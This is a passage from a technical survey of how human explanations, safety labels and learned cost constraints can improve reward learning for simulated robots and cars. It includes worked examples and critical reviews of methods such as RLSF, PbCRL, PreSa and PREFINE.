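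Setting the weights is therefore harder than ranking the hazards by severity. A designer who cares only about collisions may still need a high weight for potholes, because other cars can hit a car that is stuck in one. The same applies to the default reasons, as the second row shows. Kazantzidis and colleagues advise care wherever hazards interact. Their published significance tests cover only the standard game, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

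In these experiments, every method that learns from people combines progress and hazards in a single score. No baseline learns a separate cost for unsafe states or imposes safety as a constraint, as Gong and colleagues do, so it is unknown whether graded labels work better than a cost model trained on the same answers. The standard game would be a good place to test this, because people answering DROPJ's questions already mark each clip as safe or unsafe, and ilkaza has made the project's data and trained models public.

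## Explanations as extra training signals for the reward model

In the driving experiments, a justification changed only the strength of a label. Several other methods leave the label at 0 or 1 and use the person's explanation separately, usually in a second loss.

A second loss can help when two reward models predict the same choices. For example, a model that penalises grass and one that penalises hard steering may predict the same choice between clips A and B. A graded label can't distinguish the two models, because it only changes the size of the reward gap between the clips, and both models can produce that gap. An explanation loss can distinguish them if the explanation is relevant to how they differ.

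### Marked moments

Karalus asks for marks showing when the decisive events happened, such as steps 8 to 11 of clip B. The idea comes from how teachers often highlight the essential parts of a task for a student.

To use the marks, the program needs a matching description of which steps the reward model itself relies on. It calculates the model's sensitivity at each step, which is how much the score would change if the numbers describing that step changed slightly:

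1. The program makes sixteen copies of the step's state and action and adds a little random noise to each.
2. For every copy, it calculates the gradient of the score with respect to each input number. It then averages the gradients over the copies, which makes the result more stable.
3. It drops the signs of these averages and adds them up, which gives one sensitivity figure for the step.
4. A sigmoid function converts the figure into a number between 0 and 1, and the program compares this with the person's mark (1 for a marked step, 0 for an unmarked one) using the cross-entropy loss.

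The loss for a few values of the sensitivity figure shows the effect.

| Sensitivity | After the sigmoid | Loss if the step is marked | Loss if it is unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Training therefore raises the sensitivity on marked steps and lowers it on the others. In practice, Karalus softens the marks slightly, so that the model does not have to match them exactly. He also adds a third loss, which grows with the total sensitivity, because people usually pick out only a few steps:

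total loss = preference loss + 0.25 × annotation loss + 0.23 × structural loss

The marks on steps 8 to 11 make the score more sensitive to what happens in those steps, but they don't lower it. The model has to learn from the preference that whatever happened there was bad. The sensitivity figure also adds up all the inputs, so the model can match the marks by responding to either the steering or the grass. Karalus considered letting people mark individual inputs but decided against it, because a robot's state may mix camera and laser-scanner readings that people find hard to interpret, and the number of options would add to the mental load.

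The method also treats unmarked steps as irrelevant, which people may not intend. If somebody marks only the four steps on the grass, the loss pushes the model to respond less to everything in the other 36 steps of the two clips, including progress along the track. To counteract this, the training data needs pairs of safe clips in which the person marks the steps where one car pulls ahead.

The method may also have trouble with forbidden states. It extends PEBBLE, whose reward model gives scores between −1 and 1 and is least sensitive to its input near those limits. If the extended version keeps the limits, a model that already scores grass close to −1 would barely react to small changes in the input there. The annotation loss would penalize this as a failure to rely on the marked steps, and would push the model away from the strong penalty that a designer wants. Karalus does not discuss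 this case, and only an experiment could show whether it matters.

He tested the method on three simulated walking machines (Walker, HalfCheetah and Hopper) and compared it with unmodified PEBBLE. He did ten runs per condition, each with two million training steps and 700 comparisons of clips up to 50 steps long. Every 10,000 steps, he measured the agent's true reward over five episodes.

When the answers contained no errors, the average reward during training was higher with marks in all three tasks. The confidence intervals overlapped for Walker and HalfCheetah, so the gain was conclusive only for Hopper. Both methods reached the same final reward, so the marks made learning faster but did not produce a better agent. Karalus also tested five patterns of human error from a standard benchmark, B-Pref, and found significantly faster learning with some of them and no loss of performance with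 the rest.

A program supplied all the answers. It took the preferences from the true reward and the marks from an already trained policy, using another gradient-based technique to find the steps that influenced that policy. A person might mark quite different steps. The program's marks may also have been unusually easy for the reward model to match, since both the marks and the model's sensitivities came from gradients. Karalus defends using a program by arguing that a study with a few participants could not have shown the gains with statistical confidence. He measured total reward and learning speed, but not safety, such as how often a machine fell over.

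It may also be possible to find the important steps without asking people to mark them. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) uses a world model to estimate how important each state in a clip was, then uses that estimate to guide reward learning. Karalus compares his method only with PEBBLE, so his results don't show whether a person's marks would add anything to such an estimate. They might help in the grass example, because a model of how a car moves contains no rule about where the car is allowed to drive.

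### Reason tags

Nayak and colleagues collect tags that describe in general terms what was good about the preferred clip, without pointing to a specific moment. Their simulated robot must cross off-road terrain to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The two runs a person compares always have the same start, goal and obstacles.

The neural network that predicts the choice and the reasons receives features for each step, such as the progress made, the distance to the goal and the distance to the nearest obstacle. A shared layer of 256 units converts these features into an internal representation. One output, the reward head, uses this representation to score each step. The other, the reason head, uses the average representation over the whole clip to give a probability for each reason on the list.

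Suppose the list has three reasons, and the person ticks "safe clearance" and "smoothness" but not "shorter path". If the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, the reason loss is

−ln 0.6 − ln 0.7 − ln(1 − 0.5) = 1.56

Nayak and colleagues multiply the reason loss by 0.2, so it adds 0.31 to the total loss. This equals the preference loss when the model gives the preferred option a probability of 73%.

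The robot never uses the predicted reasons. After training the network, the researchers freeze it and train the policy on the sum of the reward head's score and a formula written by an engineer. The tags can affect the robot only through the shared layer. The network can predict "safe clearance" only if this layer keeps information about the distance to obstacles, which the reward head can then use. But the reason loss doesn't require the reward head to use that information or give it much weight.

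The total loss also has a third part, a regularisation term that uses no human feedback. It penalises large scores and sudden changes in score between consecutive steps. Nayak and colleagues add it because comparisons alone do not determine the scores of individual steps.

They collected 350 queries, used 90% of them for training, and trained the reward model with four losses. They gave the learned reward a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 relative to the engineer's formula. A run counts as a success if the robot reaches the goal in time without a collision. Clearance is the robot's smallest distance from obstacles or unsafe regions during a run. The last column shows how often three people preferred each policy when they compared runs without knowing which policy had produced them.

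| Weight of learned reward | Losses used | Success | Clearance | Preferred in blind comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Preference only | 66.7% | 1.82 | 33.1% |
| 0.1 | Preference and reasons | 73.3% | 1.90 | 65.4% |
| 0.1 | Preference and regularisation | 75.0% | 1.80 | 68.3% |
| 0.1 | All three | 78.3% | 1.99 | 67.2% |
| 0.2 | Preference only | 65.0% | 1.78 | 23.1% |
| 0.2 | Preference and reasons | 68.3% | 2.01 | 66.6% |
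| 0.2 | Preference and regularisation | 81.7% | 2.05 | 81.8% |
| 0.2 | All three | 73.3% | 2.18 | 80.0% |

Adding tags to preferences improved every measure at both weights and at least doubled the blind ratings. But regularisation alone gave a higher success rate and a better rating than tags alone at both weights, and it doesn't require anyone to tick boxes. At the higher weight, adding tags to the regularised model lowered the success rate from 81.7% to 73.3%.

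The tags may therefore have helped partly by acting as a regulariser, regardless of their content. With only 315 choices to learn from, a network can fit them with erratic scores that mislead the policy. A regularisation term restrains such scores directly. A second prediction task may have a similar effect, because the shared layer has to serve both tasks and is less free to fit the peculiarities of the choices. Nayak and colleagues did not test this with a control experiment that attached each set of tags to a randomly chosen pair of clips. If the shuffled tags helped as much as the real ones, the reasons themselves would contribute nothing.

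Clearance gives the best evidence that the content of the tags matters. It rose by between 0.08 and 0.23 every time the researchers added tags, whether or not the model was already regularised. People gave "safe clearance" as one of their reasons, so this is the measure that informative tags should affect. However, the blind raters liked the regularised policies slightly less with tags than without.

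All these differences are uncertain. The success rates and their published standard deviations are exactly what two batches of 30 test runs would produce. If there were 60 runs per row, the rise from 66.7% to 73.3% means 44 successes instead of 40, a difference of less than one standard error. The largest gain from regularisation, from 39 to 49 successes, is about two standard errors, but that assumes the runs are independent, and they share a few scenes and policies. For clearance at the lower weight, the standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3 are larger than the differences.

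Nayak and colleagues, unlike Karalus, measured something related to safety. But their success rate does not separate collisions from failures to arrive in time, so it cannot show whether the policy with all three losses crashed more often or was just slower. The engineer's formula also penalized collisions heavily and penalized going near obstacles, so the tags could only refine a policy that was already being trained to avoid danger.

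### Naming the decisive feature

The network has to learn by itself how a tag such as "safe clearance" relates to its inputs. An earlier method avoids this by having the person name one of the features from which the reward is calculated. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) taught a simulated car a driving style using seven features, including its speed and its distances from other cars and the edge of the road. The reward is linear, meaning it is a weighted sum of the features. For every pair of trajectories, the person says which one is better and which feature was most responsible for the difference.

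The learner keeps a probability for each possible set of weights and updates it after every answer, based on how likely that answer would be under each set. It uses the Bradley-Terry model to calculate the probability of the person's choice between two trajectories. To calculate the probability that the person names a particular feature, it multiplies the size of each feature's weight by how much the trajectories differ in that feature, then applies the same exponential formula to the results. Under this formula, a person is most likely to name the feature that contributed most to the difference in reward.

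This can settle the earlier confusion between grass and steering. Suppose car B drove on the grass for four steps and steered hard during them, car A did neither, and the learner considers only two possible rewards. One subtracts a point for each step on the grass, and the other subtracts a point for each step of hard steering.

| | Reward that penalises grass | Reward that penalises steering |
|---|---|---|
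| Belief before the query | 50% | 50% |
| Probability that the person prefers A | 98% | 98% |
| Belief after the person prefers A | 50% | 50% |
| Probability that the person names grass | 98% | 2% |
| Belief after the person names grass | 98% | 2% |

The choice alone leaves the two possibilities equally likely, but the named feature almost rules one out. Basu and colleagues describe this as updating a belief, although it is closely related to adding a second loss. The update multiplies the probability of the choice by the probability of the named feature, and the negative logarithm of that product is the sum of a preference loss and a feature loss.

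In simulations with 20 different true rewards and up to 40 queries, these richer queries led to a learned reward significantly closer to the true one, and to better driving under the true reward, than plain comparisons did. The advantage remained when the simulated person made realistic mistakes.

Basu and colleagues ran another simulation that comes close to the control missing for reason tags. They varied how reliably the simulated person named the right feature. With random feature answers, the method did about as well as plain comparisons, and it improved steadily as the answers became more accurate, so the benefit came from the content of the answers. This result applies to a linear reward with a known list of features, where a named feature has an exact mathematical meaning that a tag in a neural network lacks.

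Ten people then answered 20 queries of each type. Each of them compared the two resulting cars in ten new situations, and they chose the car trained with feature queries 74% of the time. That car was trained on more answers, though, because each feature query contains two questions.

The two methods also showed people different clips. Each selects the queries expected to be most informative, and the method with feature questions tends to select pairs that differ in only a few features. In a pilot study, people's choices were much more consistent on those pairs. According to the fitted formula, people comparing two trajectories one unit of reward apart would choose the worse one about 17% of the time with plain comparisons and less than 1% with the richer queries. Basu and colleagues suggest that the clips may have been easier to compare, though participants also felt that the feature question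 helped them. The study with real people therefore measures the combined effect of the feature question and the choice of clips.

The study measured safety only through a rating by participants. They agreed more strongly that the car trained with feature queries had "the right combination of safety and efficiency", but the researchers did not count collisions or departures from the road. The researchers had also removed rewards that encouraged crashing before generating the clips, so participants had little opportunity to teach the car about serious danger.

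The need for a list of meaningful features also limits the method. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that features a neural network learns from raw sensor data may be impossible to explain to a user. A designer who can list "steps on the grass" as a feature has already specified much of the danger. The user's answer then shows how much that feature matters, but it cannot add a danger missing from the list.

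### The features a person leaves out

When people explain a choice, they also imply that whatever they didn't mention was unimportant. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun et al., 2024) turns this into extra training data. If a feature was unimportant, the preference should stay the same when the two options swap their values for it, so a program can create new pairs without asking the person more questions.

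If a person comparing the driving clips prefers A and mentions only the grass, the method would turn that single answer into the following pairs.

| Pair | Preferred clip | Other clip |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 tiles, no grass, gentle steering | 7 tiles, 4 steps on grass, hard steering |
| Tiles swapped | 7 tiles, no grass, gentle steering | 5 tiles, 4 steps on grass, hard steering |
| Steering swapped | 5 tiles, no grass, hard steering | 7 tiles, 4 steps on grass, gentle steering |
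| Both swapped | 7 tiles, no grass, hard steering | 5 tiles, 4 steps on grass, gentle steering |

In the last two rows the preferred car steers hard, so a model that penalises steering can no longer predict all the choices. The number of new pairs roughly doubles with each unmentioned feature, from three pairs with two features to 31 with five.

How the program treats features that a person doesn't mention matters a great deal for unsafe states. Suppose two clips each show a car staying on the road, and the person says that distance decided the choice. Peng and colleagues chose a cautious method that swaps only the values that occur in the pair. Neither clip contains any grass, so swapping that feature changes nothing. They also describe a bolder version, which treats an unmentioned feature as irrelevant in general and gives it any possible value. This version would create a pair in which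 the car that went further is on the grass and is still preferred. The model would then learn that grass is harmless, only because the person had no reason to mention it.

They combine the swaps with a second source of information, which is a preference for each feature separately, such as whether the colour or the size of mushroom A is better than that of mushroom B. The two losses share the total:

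total loss = (1 − β) × preference loss + β × feature loss

with β = 0.5, the value that worked best.

The main experiments use pictures of mushrooms with six features, such as colour and smell. The learner uses answers from a simulated person who makes no mistakes to work out how much each feature contributes to a mushroom's value. Peng and colleagues tested preferences alone, with each addition separately, and with both, which isolates the effect of saying which features mattered. With few examples, each addition made the learned reward more accurate, and the two together worked best. The advantage was largest when only one of the six features affected the reward, because a stated reason then rules out the most alternatives.

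A test with 36 people gave a similar ranking. Twelve people were assigned to each of three query types, and each person answered 30 queries. The researchers gave participants a reward function and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score from it, so the preferences were not their own. The study therefore shows that people can report which parts of a known rule they used, but not that they can identify what led them to an intuitive judgement about a video, such as a driving clip.

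The mushroom task also lacks most of what makes reinforcement learning hard. Each choice is a single decision with no later consequences, and a program can swap two mushrooms' colours freely. Swapping the steering of two cars would change where they go, so the swapped pair may describe physically impossible drives. A reward model can still use such a pair if it scores a short list of features, but not if it scores camera pictures. Peng and colleagues measured how accurately the model identified the best option, and neither of their tasks had unsafe states.

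### Reasons in people's own words

Free text lets people give reasons that the designer of a list of features or tags didn't think of, but a program then has to interpret it. In their second task, Peng and colleagues used people's written descriptions of which flights they would book. GPT-4, a language model, marked which of eight features each description mentioned, such as the price or the number of stops. With 20 different reward functions, the full method produced a more accurate reward than plain preferences did from the same number of examples. The full method also used preferences for individual features, so this result does not show how much the written descriptions contributed.

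*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lets people name their own criteria and then compare two recordings of a robot on each of them. The learned reward depends on the criterion, so one pair of recordings can provide several training signals. In an example run of a table-setting task, the reward learned from single preferences jumped near the end, at a moment when the robot had completed no major part of the task. The rewards for the named criteria rose around the matching events. This resembles the effect on timing that Karalus sought with marks, but here nobody had to mark the moments, presumably because a narrow criterion applies to fewer of them.

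This comparison changes the amount of feedback as well as its form, because each pair of recordings yields several labels instead of one. Collecting them was about 50% faster per label, since people watched each pair only once for all the criteria. If this means that each label took half as long, three criteria per pair would still take one and a half times as long as a single preference. The example is also only one run, and it concerns when the reward appears, not whether the robot avoids danger. An approach like this could still suit dangers that the designer has overlooked, because a person who notices one in a recording can add a criterion such as "stays away from the edge".

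### Explanations that the agent gives

People can also check the reward model's reasons instead of supplying their own. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that has learned from recordings of drivers stopping for a pedestrian with dogs. The recordings never show dogs on their own, so a reward for stopping only when a pedestrian is present fits the data as well as a reward for stopping for pedestrians or dogs. A car trained on the first reward might run over a stray dog.

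Their method first uses pairs of ranked trajectories to assign a probability to each possible reward. The program takes the most probable one and shows a tester its value in a particular state and how much each feature contributed. In the example, this would show that the dogs contribute very little. If the tester rejects the explanation, the program shows the one that another possible reward would give for the same state, and the tester says which of the two is closer to the right reasoning. The program then updates the probabilities and shows the explanation for the reward that is now most probable, repeating the process until the tester accepts every explanation.

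This directly addresses reward misidentification, because it can expose a wrong reward that predicts all the recorded preferences correctly. The tester doesn't need to think of the stray dog in advance, and no car has to drive towards a dog, because an ordinary recorded scene with a pedestrian and dogs is enough to reveal the faulty reasoning. Mahmud and colleagues also point out that it works with non-linear rewards, unlike the feature queries of Basu and colleagues. They report that it improved reward alignment in five domains.

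For linear rewards, the program assigns zero probability to every reward that conflicts with any of the tester's answers, so a single mistaken ranking can permanently eliminate the correct reward. Saliency maps, one of the explanation types, show how strongly a feature affects the reward but not in which direction. A tester could approve a map that highlights the dogs even if the car had learned to prefer driving towards them, though the reward value shown beside the map would give some warning.

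Two studies from 2026 let a robot tell people which feature it needs help with. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people responded by guiding a robot arm through the right motion, which gave the learner demonstrations instead of preferences. The learned reward improved on average only when the robot had named the feature. People who did not get this explanation often misjudged which feature was the problem. Part of the gain depended on weighting the demonstrations by their estimated reliability, and the study reports the better result for explanations combined with this weighting.

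*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) returns to preferences and separates the effects of explanations and priors more cleanly. Twelve people each taught the robot under four conditions, which varied whether there was an explanation and whether the learner had an informative prior (its belief about the reward before the first answer). After ten queries, the explanation had a large and statistically significant effect on the learned reward (F = 71.92, p < 0.001), and the effect was greater with the informative prior. These explanations help people focus their attention when they choose, rather than telling the learner why they chose, as a justification does.

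The study again measured the quality of the reward, not contact with unsafe states. Participants' responses also suggested that the explanation could conflict with their wish to balance several objectives. For example, a person comparing two driving clips who has just been told that the car is uncertain about speed might compare the two speeds and pay too little attention to a wheel on the grass.

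## Learning a separate safety constraint from human feedback

Graded labels, reason tags and marked moments all contribute to a single score, so enough progress on the task can outweigh a danger. The main alternative is to ask people about safety separately and let the agent pursue its task only within a limit on unsafe behaviour.

### A limit instead of a penalty

Constrained reinforcement learning gives every step two numbers, a reward and a cost. The cost might be 1 for a step on the grass and 0 for any other step. The designer also sets a cost budget, d, and the learner looks for a policy that will

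maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

Researchers call a decision problem of this form a constrained Markov decision process.

Suppose a car can follow either of two policies. The single reward below subtracts 1.2 tiles for each step on the grass, as in the earlier short-cut example. The budget allows 10 such steps per drive.

| Policy | Tiles | Steps on grass | Single reward | Within the budget? |
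|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 200 | 0 | 200 | Yes |
| Quick | 250 | 30 | 250 − 36 = 214 | No |

The quick policy scores higher under the single reward, but it violates the constraint. Any penalty above 50/30 = 1.67 tiles would also have made the careful policy score higher, but the designer would have to know how both policies perform to calculate that figure. On a track where the quick policy covers 300 tiles, the penalty would have to exceed 3.33 tiles, but the budget of 10 would not need to change.

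Most constrained learners enforce the budget with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which is a penalty that the program adjusts during training. The policy maximises reward − λ × cost, and after each round the program updates the penalty:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (cost − d))

Here η is a step size. In this example, η = 0.05 and λ starts at 0. The careful policy always scores 200.

| Round | λ | Quick policy's score | Policy chosen | Cost |
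|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 250 | Quick | 30 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 220 | Quick | 30 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 190 | Careful | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 205 | Quick | 30 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 175 | Careful | 0 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 190 | Careful | 0 |

Round 7 is the same as round 4, so from then on the car drives quickly in one round out of three, and its average cost is exactly 10. A real policy changes more gradually and may settle somewhere in between. The budget limits only the average cost, so a car that spends 30 steps on the grass in a third of its drives satisfies the constraint. If the agent must never enter a state, the budget has to be 0, and λ then keeps rising as long as any violations remain.

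A constrained learner still needs a cost for each step. When nobody can write a formula for that cost, researchers can train a cost model on people's answers to questions, and they have tried several kinds of question.

### Labelling segments as safe or unsafe

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, assume that the designer knows the reward, such as travel time, and the budget, but not the cost. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), an evaluator watches a whole run and then labels each of its segments. The evaluator may be a person or a program that computes the cost. A segment is unsafe if the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in it. The researchers prefer this rule to an overall judgement because they expect people to apply it more consistently.

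A segment's label doesn't show which step was unsafe, so RLSF gives every step the label of its segment and trains a classifier on the individual steps. Ideally, a state's estimated chance of being safe is then the share of its appearances that fall in safe segments. If this share is below one half, the state gets a cost of 1. In principle, the learner could instead estimate how likely each step is to be safe and multiply these probabilities to predict the segment's label. But over 1,000 steps that are each 99% likely to be safe, the product is only 0.004%, and such tiny numbers make training unstable.

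In the earlier example, clip B contains four steps on grass and sixteen on tarmac, and all twenty would be labelled "unsafe". Grass appears only in unsafe segments, so its share of safe labels is 0, while ordinary tarmac also appears in many safe segments and keeps a high share. A stretch of tarmac just before a bend where the car usually slides off might also fall below one half, even though the car is still on the road.

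Chirra and colleagues treat such false alarms as a bias that more data or shorter segments should reduce. They can guarantee there is no bias only if each label covers a single step. The bias might sometimes help with moving dangers. RLSF could learn to avoid the dangerous approaches to obstacles that DROPJ's justifications missed, if a collision usually follows within the same segment.

To reduce labelling, RLSF shows the evaluator only runs that contain enough new states. It groups similar states to identify new ones, and it queries the evaluator less often as the agent's behaviour becomes familiar.

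The tests used simulated robots with speed limits or obstacles. For comparison, the researchers trained agents with the same constrained algorithm using the true cost. Each cell gives the return, followed by the violation rate or, for the two Goal tasks, the total cost.

| Task | True cost | RLSF |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,787; 0.42% | 2,113; 0.06% |
| Walker2d | 2,947; 0.16% | 2,783; 0.05% |
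| Point Circle | 45.3; 0.4% | 36.4; 1.9% |
| Point Goal, budget 40 | 26.2; 34.2 | 24.7; 35.1 |
| Car Goal, budget 40 | 27.4; 41.7 | 24.3; 41.3 |

Learning the cost from labels reduced the return but had little effect on safety in most of these tasks. The loss of return is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the true-cost figures come from the best run, while the RLSF figures are averages over six runs.

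### Asking which trajectory is safer

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) also assumes a known reward, but its method, PbCRL, has to learn both the cost and the limit. The feedback on each pair of trajectories indicates which one is safer and whether each one is safe. PbCRL applies the Bradley-Terry model to the comparison, with lower cost taking the place of higher reward.

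The safety answer becomes a comparison too. The learner compares the trajectory with an imaginary one exactly at the limit, which has a learned cost of 0:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(C))

where C is the trajectory's learned cost. Unlike ordinary comparisons, this fixes the zero point of the scale. Zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe, and the policy must keep its average learned cost at or below it.

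A cost model can rank every trajectory correctly and still get the average cost wrong. Suppose a car spends 5 steps on the grass in each of nine drives and 200 in the tenth. Its average is 24.5, which is over a budget of 20. A model that scores the tenth drive at 100 and the others correctly ranks the drives in the right order and identifies the one unsafe drive, but its average is 14.5, so the policy appears to meet the budget. Li and colleagues argue that real costs often have a long tail like this because one failure leads to others. For example, a robot that has just hit an obstacle is more likely to be in danger again soon. They find that the plain Bradley-Terry model tends to learn a more symmetrical distribution of costs and underestimate the average.

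Their remedy is a "dead zone" above the limit. Training pushes unsafe trajectories above a cost of δ instead of merely above 0, by using

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(C − δ)))

For an unsafe trajectory with a learned cost of 1, the ordinary loss pushes the cost up with a slope of 0.27, and setting δ = 1 increases the slope to 0.50. Another loss term encourages costs to vary between trajectories, which gives the policy a clearer signal about what to avoid.

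A program used the true cost to answer 20,000 queries, 18,000 before policy training and 2,000 during it. The later answers were also used to adjust δ so that the model would classify the same share of trajectories as unsafe as the program did. The table shows the return and the true cost on three tasks in which a small robot must navigate around obstacles and each collision adds one point of cost. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps.

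| Task and limit | Trained on true cost | PbCRL | Plain Bradley-Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 23.5; 20.7 | 23.4; 18.5 | 24.3; 27.0 | 5.8; 8.2 |
| Push, 35 | 4.8; 36.2 | 3.2; 34.9 | 4.1; 41.9 | 1.1; 20.1 |
| Button, 40 | 9.0; 38.3 | 8.7; 37.5 | 9.0; 50.8 | −2.0; 4.3 |

On Goal, the policy trained with the plain Bradley-Terry model had an average learned cost of 0.12, just above the limit of 0. It had therefore roughly met the constraint it was given, but its true cost was 35% over the real limit. Prediction accuracy did not reveal the problem. On Button, the plain model was slightly more accurate than PbCRL (82% against 80%), but the policy trained with it exceeded the limit by almost 11 collisions. Tien and colleagues found a similar mismatch between accuracy and behaviour in reward models.

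RLSF made the opposite error in these tests. On Goal, it estimated a cost of about 90 for a policy whose true cost was 8, and the robot became too cautious to do its task. Li and colleagues attribute this to labels that covered whole trajectories. RLSF came close to the full return in Chirra and colleagues' Point Goal experiment, which also allowed twice the budget, so its results seem to depend strongly on the set-up.

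PbCRL needs careful tuning as well. On Goal, the true cost was 28.1 without a dead zone, 18.5 with δ = 1 and 16.5 with δ = 2. Without the 2,000 queries during policy training, it was 22.7, above the limit. The researchers could compare these settings because they knew the true cost, but a designer who relies on people's answers would not know it.

### A constraint without a cost model

Gong and colleagues argue that errors in learned rewards and costs build up over long runs. Their method, PreSa, therefore trains the policy directly from a fixed set of recordings. For each pair of segments, a person says which one does the task better, leaving safety aside, and whether each one is safe.

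The program first trains a reference policy to imitate all the recordings. It then scores each segment by how much more likely the new policy is than the reference policy to act as the agent did there:

score = β × sum of ln(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s))

For the preferences, similar scores replace the summed rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula. This follows from the regret model of preferences. For safety, PreSa compares the score with the average over all segments:

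P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score − average)))

Suppose the new policy is half as likely as the reference policy to repeat each of clip B's four steps on the grass, and equally likely to repeat the rest. With β = 1, the score is 4 × ln 0.5 = −2.77. If the average is 0, the formula gives a 94% probability that the segment is unsafe, which matches the person's label.

The constraint requires the average probability of the correct safety label to be at least 0.9 or 0.95, depending on the group of tasks. A Lagrange multiplier balances this constraint against the preferences. In the simulated experiments, the program used a cost budget to decide which segments to label unsafe, but the training itself doesn't use one. Real people label segments using their own judgement instead of a budget.

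The main experiments covered 38 tasks, each with 10,000 simulated pairs. The table compares PreSa with an adapted version of Safe RLHF, a method from language-model training that learns a reward model and a cost model before it optimises the policy. The last column shows a policy that imitated only safe recordings, which a program selected using their true cost. Each cell gives the normalised reward and cost, and a cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

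| Tasks | PreSa | Safe RLHF | Imitation of safe recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym (21) | 0.25; 1.23 | 0.32; 1.70 | 0.34; 0.75 |
| BulletGym (8) | 0.41; 0.81 | 0.59; 1.49 | 0.52; 0.82 |
| MetaDrive (9) | 0.32; 0.51 | 0.37; 1.25 | 0.18; 0.58 |

PreSa was safer than Safe RLHF in every group but earned less reward, and its average on SafetyGym was still over the limit. It stayed within the limit on 31 of the 38 tasks, compared with about 12 for Safe RLHF. Imitating the safe recordings also stayed within the limit on 31 tasks, and it earned more reward than PreSa in two of the three groups. PreSa's advantage is therefore doubtful when someone can already measure the cost of whole runs.

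It may not need all 10,000 pairs. On BulletGym, the average cost was 2.01 with 100 pairs, 1.09 with 500 and 0.84 with 2,000.

### Making an existing policy safer

The other methods train a policy for both the task and safety. In *PREFINE*, Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026) start with a policy that already does its task well but ignores safety, and adjust it using examples of safe and unsafe trajectories. They expect people to find it easier to say which of two drives is safer than to give a drive a numerical score. In the experiments, though, a program, rather than people, sorted recorded trajectories by their true cost, and the method trained on 100 safe and 20 unsafe ones.

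At each state in a safe trajectory, PREFINE draws an alternative action from the current policy and treats the recorded action as better. In an unsafe trajectory, it treats the alternative as better. These labels are often wrong for individual steps. For example, a car that slid onto the grass at step 8 may have driven well at step 3. Verma and colleagues rely on the labels being right on average, and add a loss for imitating the safe trajectories so that the policy doesn't lose its skill.

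Across the 12 tasks, the average cost fell from 5.65 to 0.36, and only one task remained above the limit of 1. The average reward also fell, from 0.87 to 0.65. In AntVelocity, the policy kept its full reward of 0.93 while its cost fell from 8.04 to 0.13, but in BallRun the reward dropped from 0.95 to 0.41. The researchers' claim that the method maintains the original reward is therefore too strong.

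PREFINE uses the cost budget only to sort the recordings. It has no multiplier that would change if the adjusted policy exceeded the budget, so it is a preference method with safety as the criterion. It needs few unsafe recordings and trains quickly, taking about an hour and a half on one task where two of the competing methods took more than ten hours.

### A reason or a second kind of label?

DROPJ also asks whether each clip is safe, but calls the answer a justification. The answer can serve as one when only one clip is unsafe, since "B is unsafe" then explains why A is better. When both clips get the same answer, the safety answers don't explain the choice.

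| Clips | Safety answers | Possible reason for preferring A |
|---|---|---|
| B crosses the grass, A does not | A safe, B unsafe | B is unsafe |
| Both cross the grass, B for longer | Both unsafe | B was on the grass for longer |
| Neither has an accident, but B is heading for an obstacle | Both safe | B was about to crash |
| Both stay on the road, A goes further | Both safe | A made more progress |

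The safety answers in the last two rows are identical, although one choice was based on danger and the other on distance. A true justification could distinguish the two choices. In the second row, the safety answers show that both clips are unacceptable, but the reason contains no general rule to that effect. PbCRL and RLSF can use such answers to raise the cost of both clips, whereas DROPJ stores the pair as equal.

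A yes-or-no safety answer is therefore better understood as a second kind of label, which DROPJ turns into a justification when it compares the clips. In the harder version of the driving game, the person's answer is closer to a real reason, because they name the most serious danger relevant to the comparison.

### What a learned constraint can guarantee

A constrained learner can at best satisfy the constraint it is given. Li and colleagues prove that PbCRL converges to a locally optimal policy under standard assumptions, but their proof applies to the learned cost, not the true cost. They also prove that the dead zone gives the learned costs a heavier tail than the ordinary loss does, but this doesn't mean the tail is correct. Even agents trained on the true cost finished slightly above the limit on Goal and Push, so optimisation also adds some error.

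Small errors in the cost model can add up over an episode and put a policy over its budget. If the model underestimates the cost by an average of e per step along the policy's own trajectories, a policy that appears to meet its budget can exceed it by e times the number of steps. Over the 1,000 steps of a Goal episode, an average error of 0.007 would account for the plain Bradley-Terry policy's 7 extra collisions. Tests on recorded trajectories may miss such errors because training steers the policy towards states where the reward is high and the predicted cost is low.

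RLSF has a stronger guarantee because its errors should all be on the cautious side. An unsafe state never appears in a segment that the evaluator has correctly labelled safe, so an ideal classifier never classifies it as safe. The learned cost is then never lower than the true cost, so any policy that meets the budget under the learned cost also meets it under the true cost. The guarantee requires the feedback to cover every state and action, the evaluator to notice every unsafe state, and the classifier to reach the exact optimum. In practice, a neural network has to generalize to states that nobody has labelled, and it may classify unsafe ones as safe.

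Gong and colleagues instead prove that the average safety score on the recorded segments will be close to the average on new segments from the same source. With 20,000 labelled segments, random sampling contributes an error of only about 0.01 at 95% confidence, and a further error term depends on how flexible the policy is. They conclude that a policy which is safe by this measure will very probably stay safe when deployed. That doesn't follow, because the deployed policy produces its own segments, which may differ from the recorded ones.

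All these results also concern averages. None of them guarantees that an agent will stay out of a forbidden state on a particular run.

### Comparing a constraint with a justified reward

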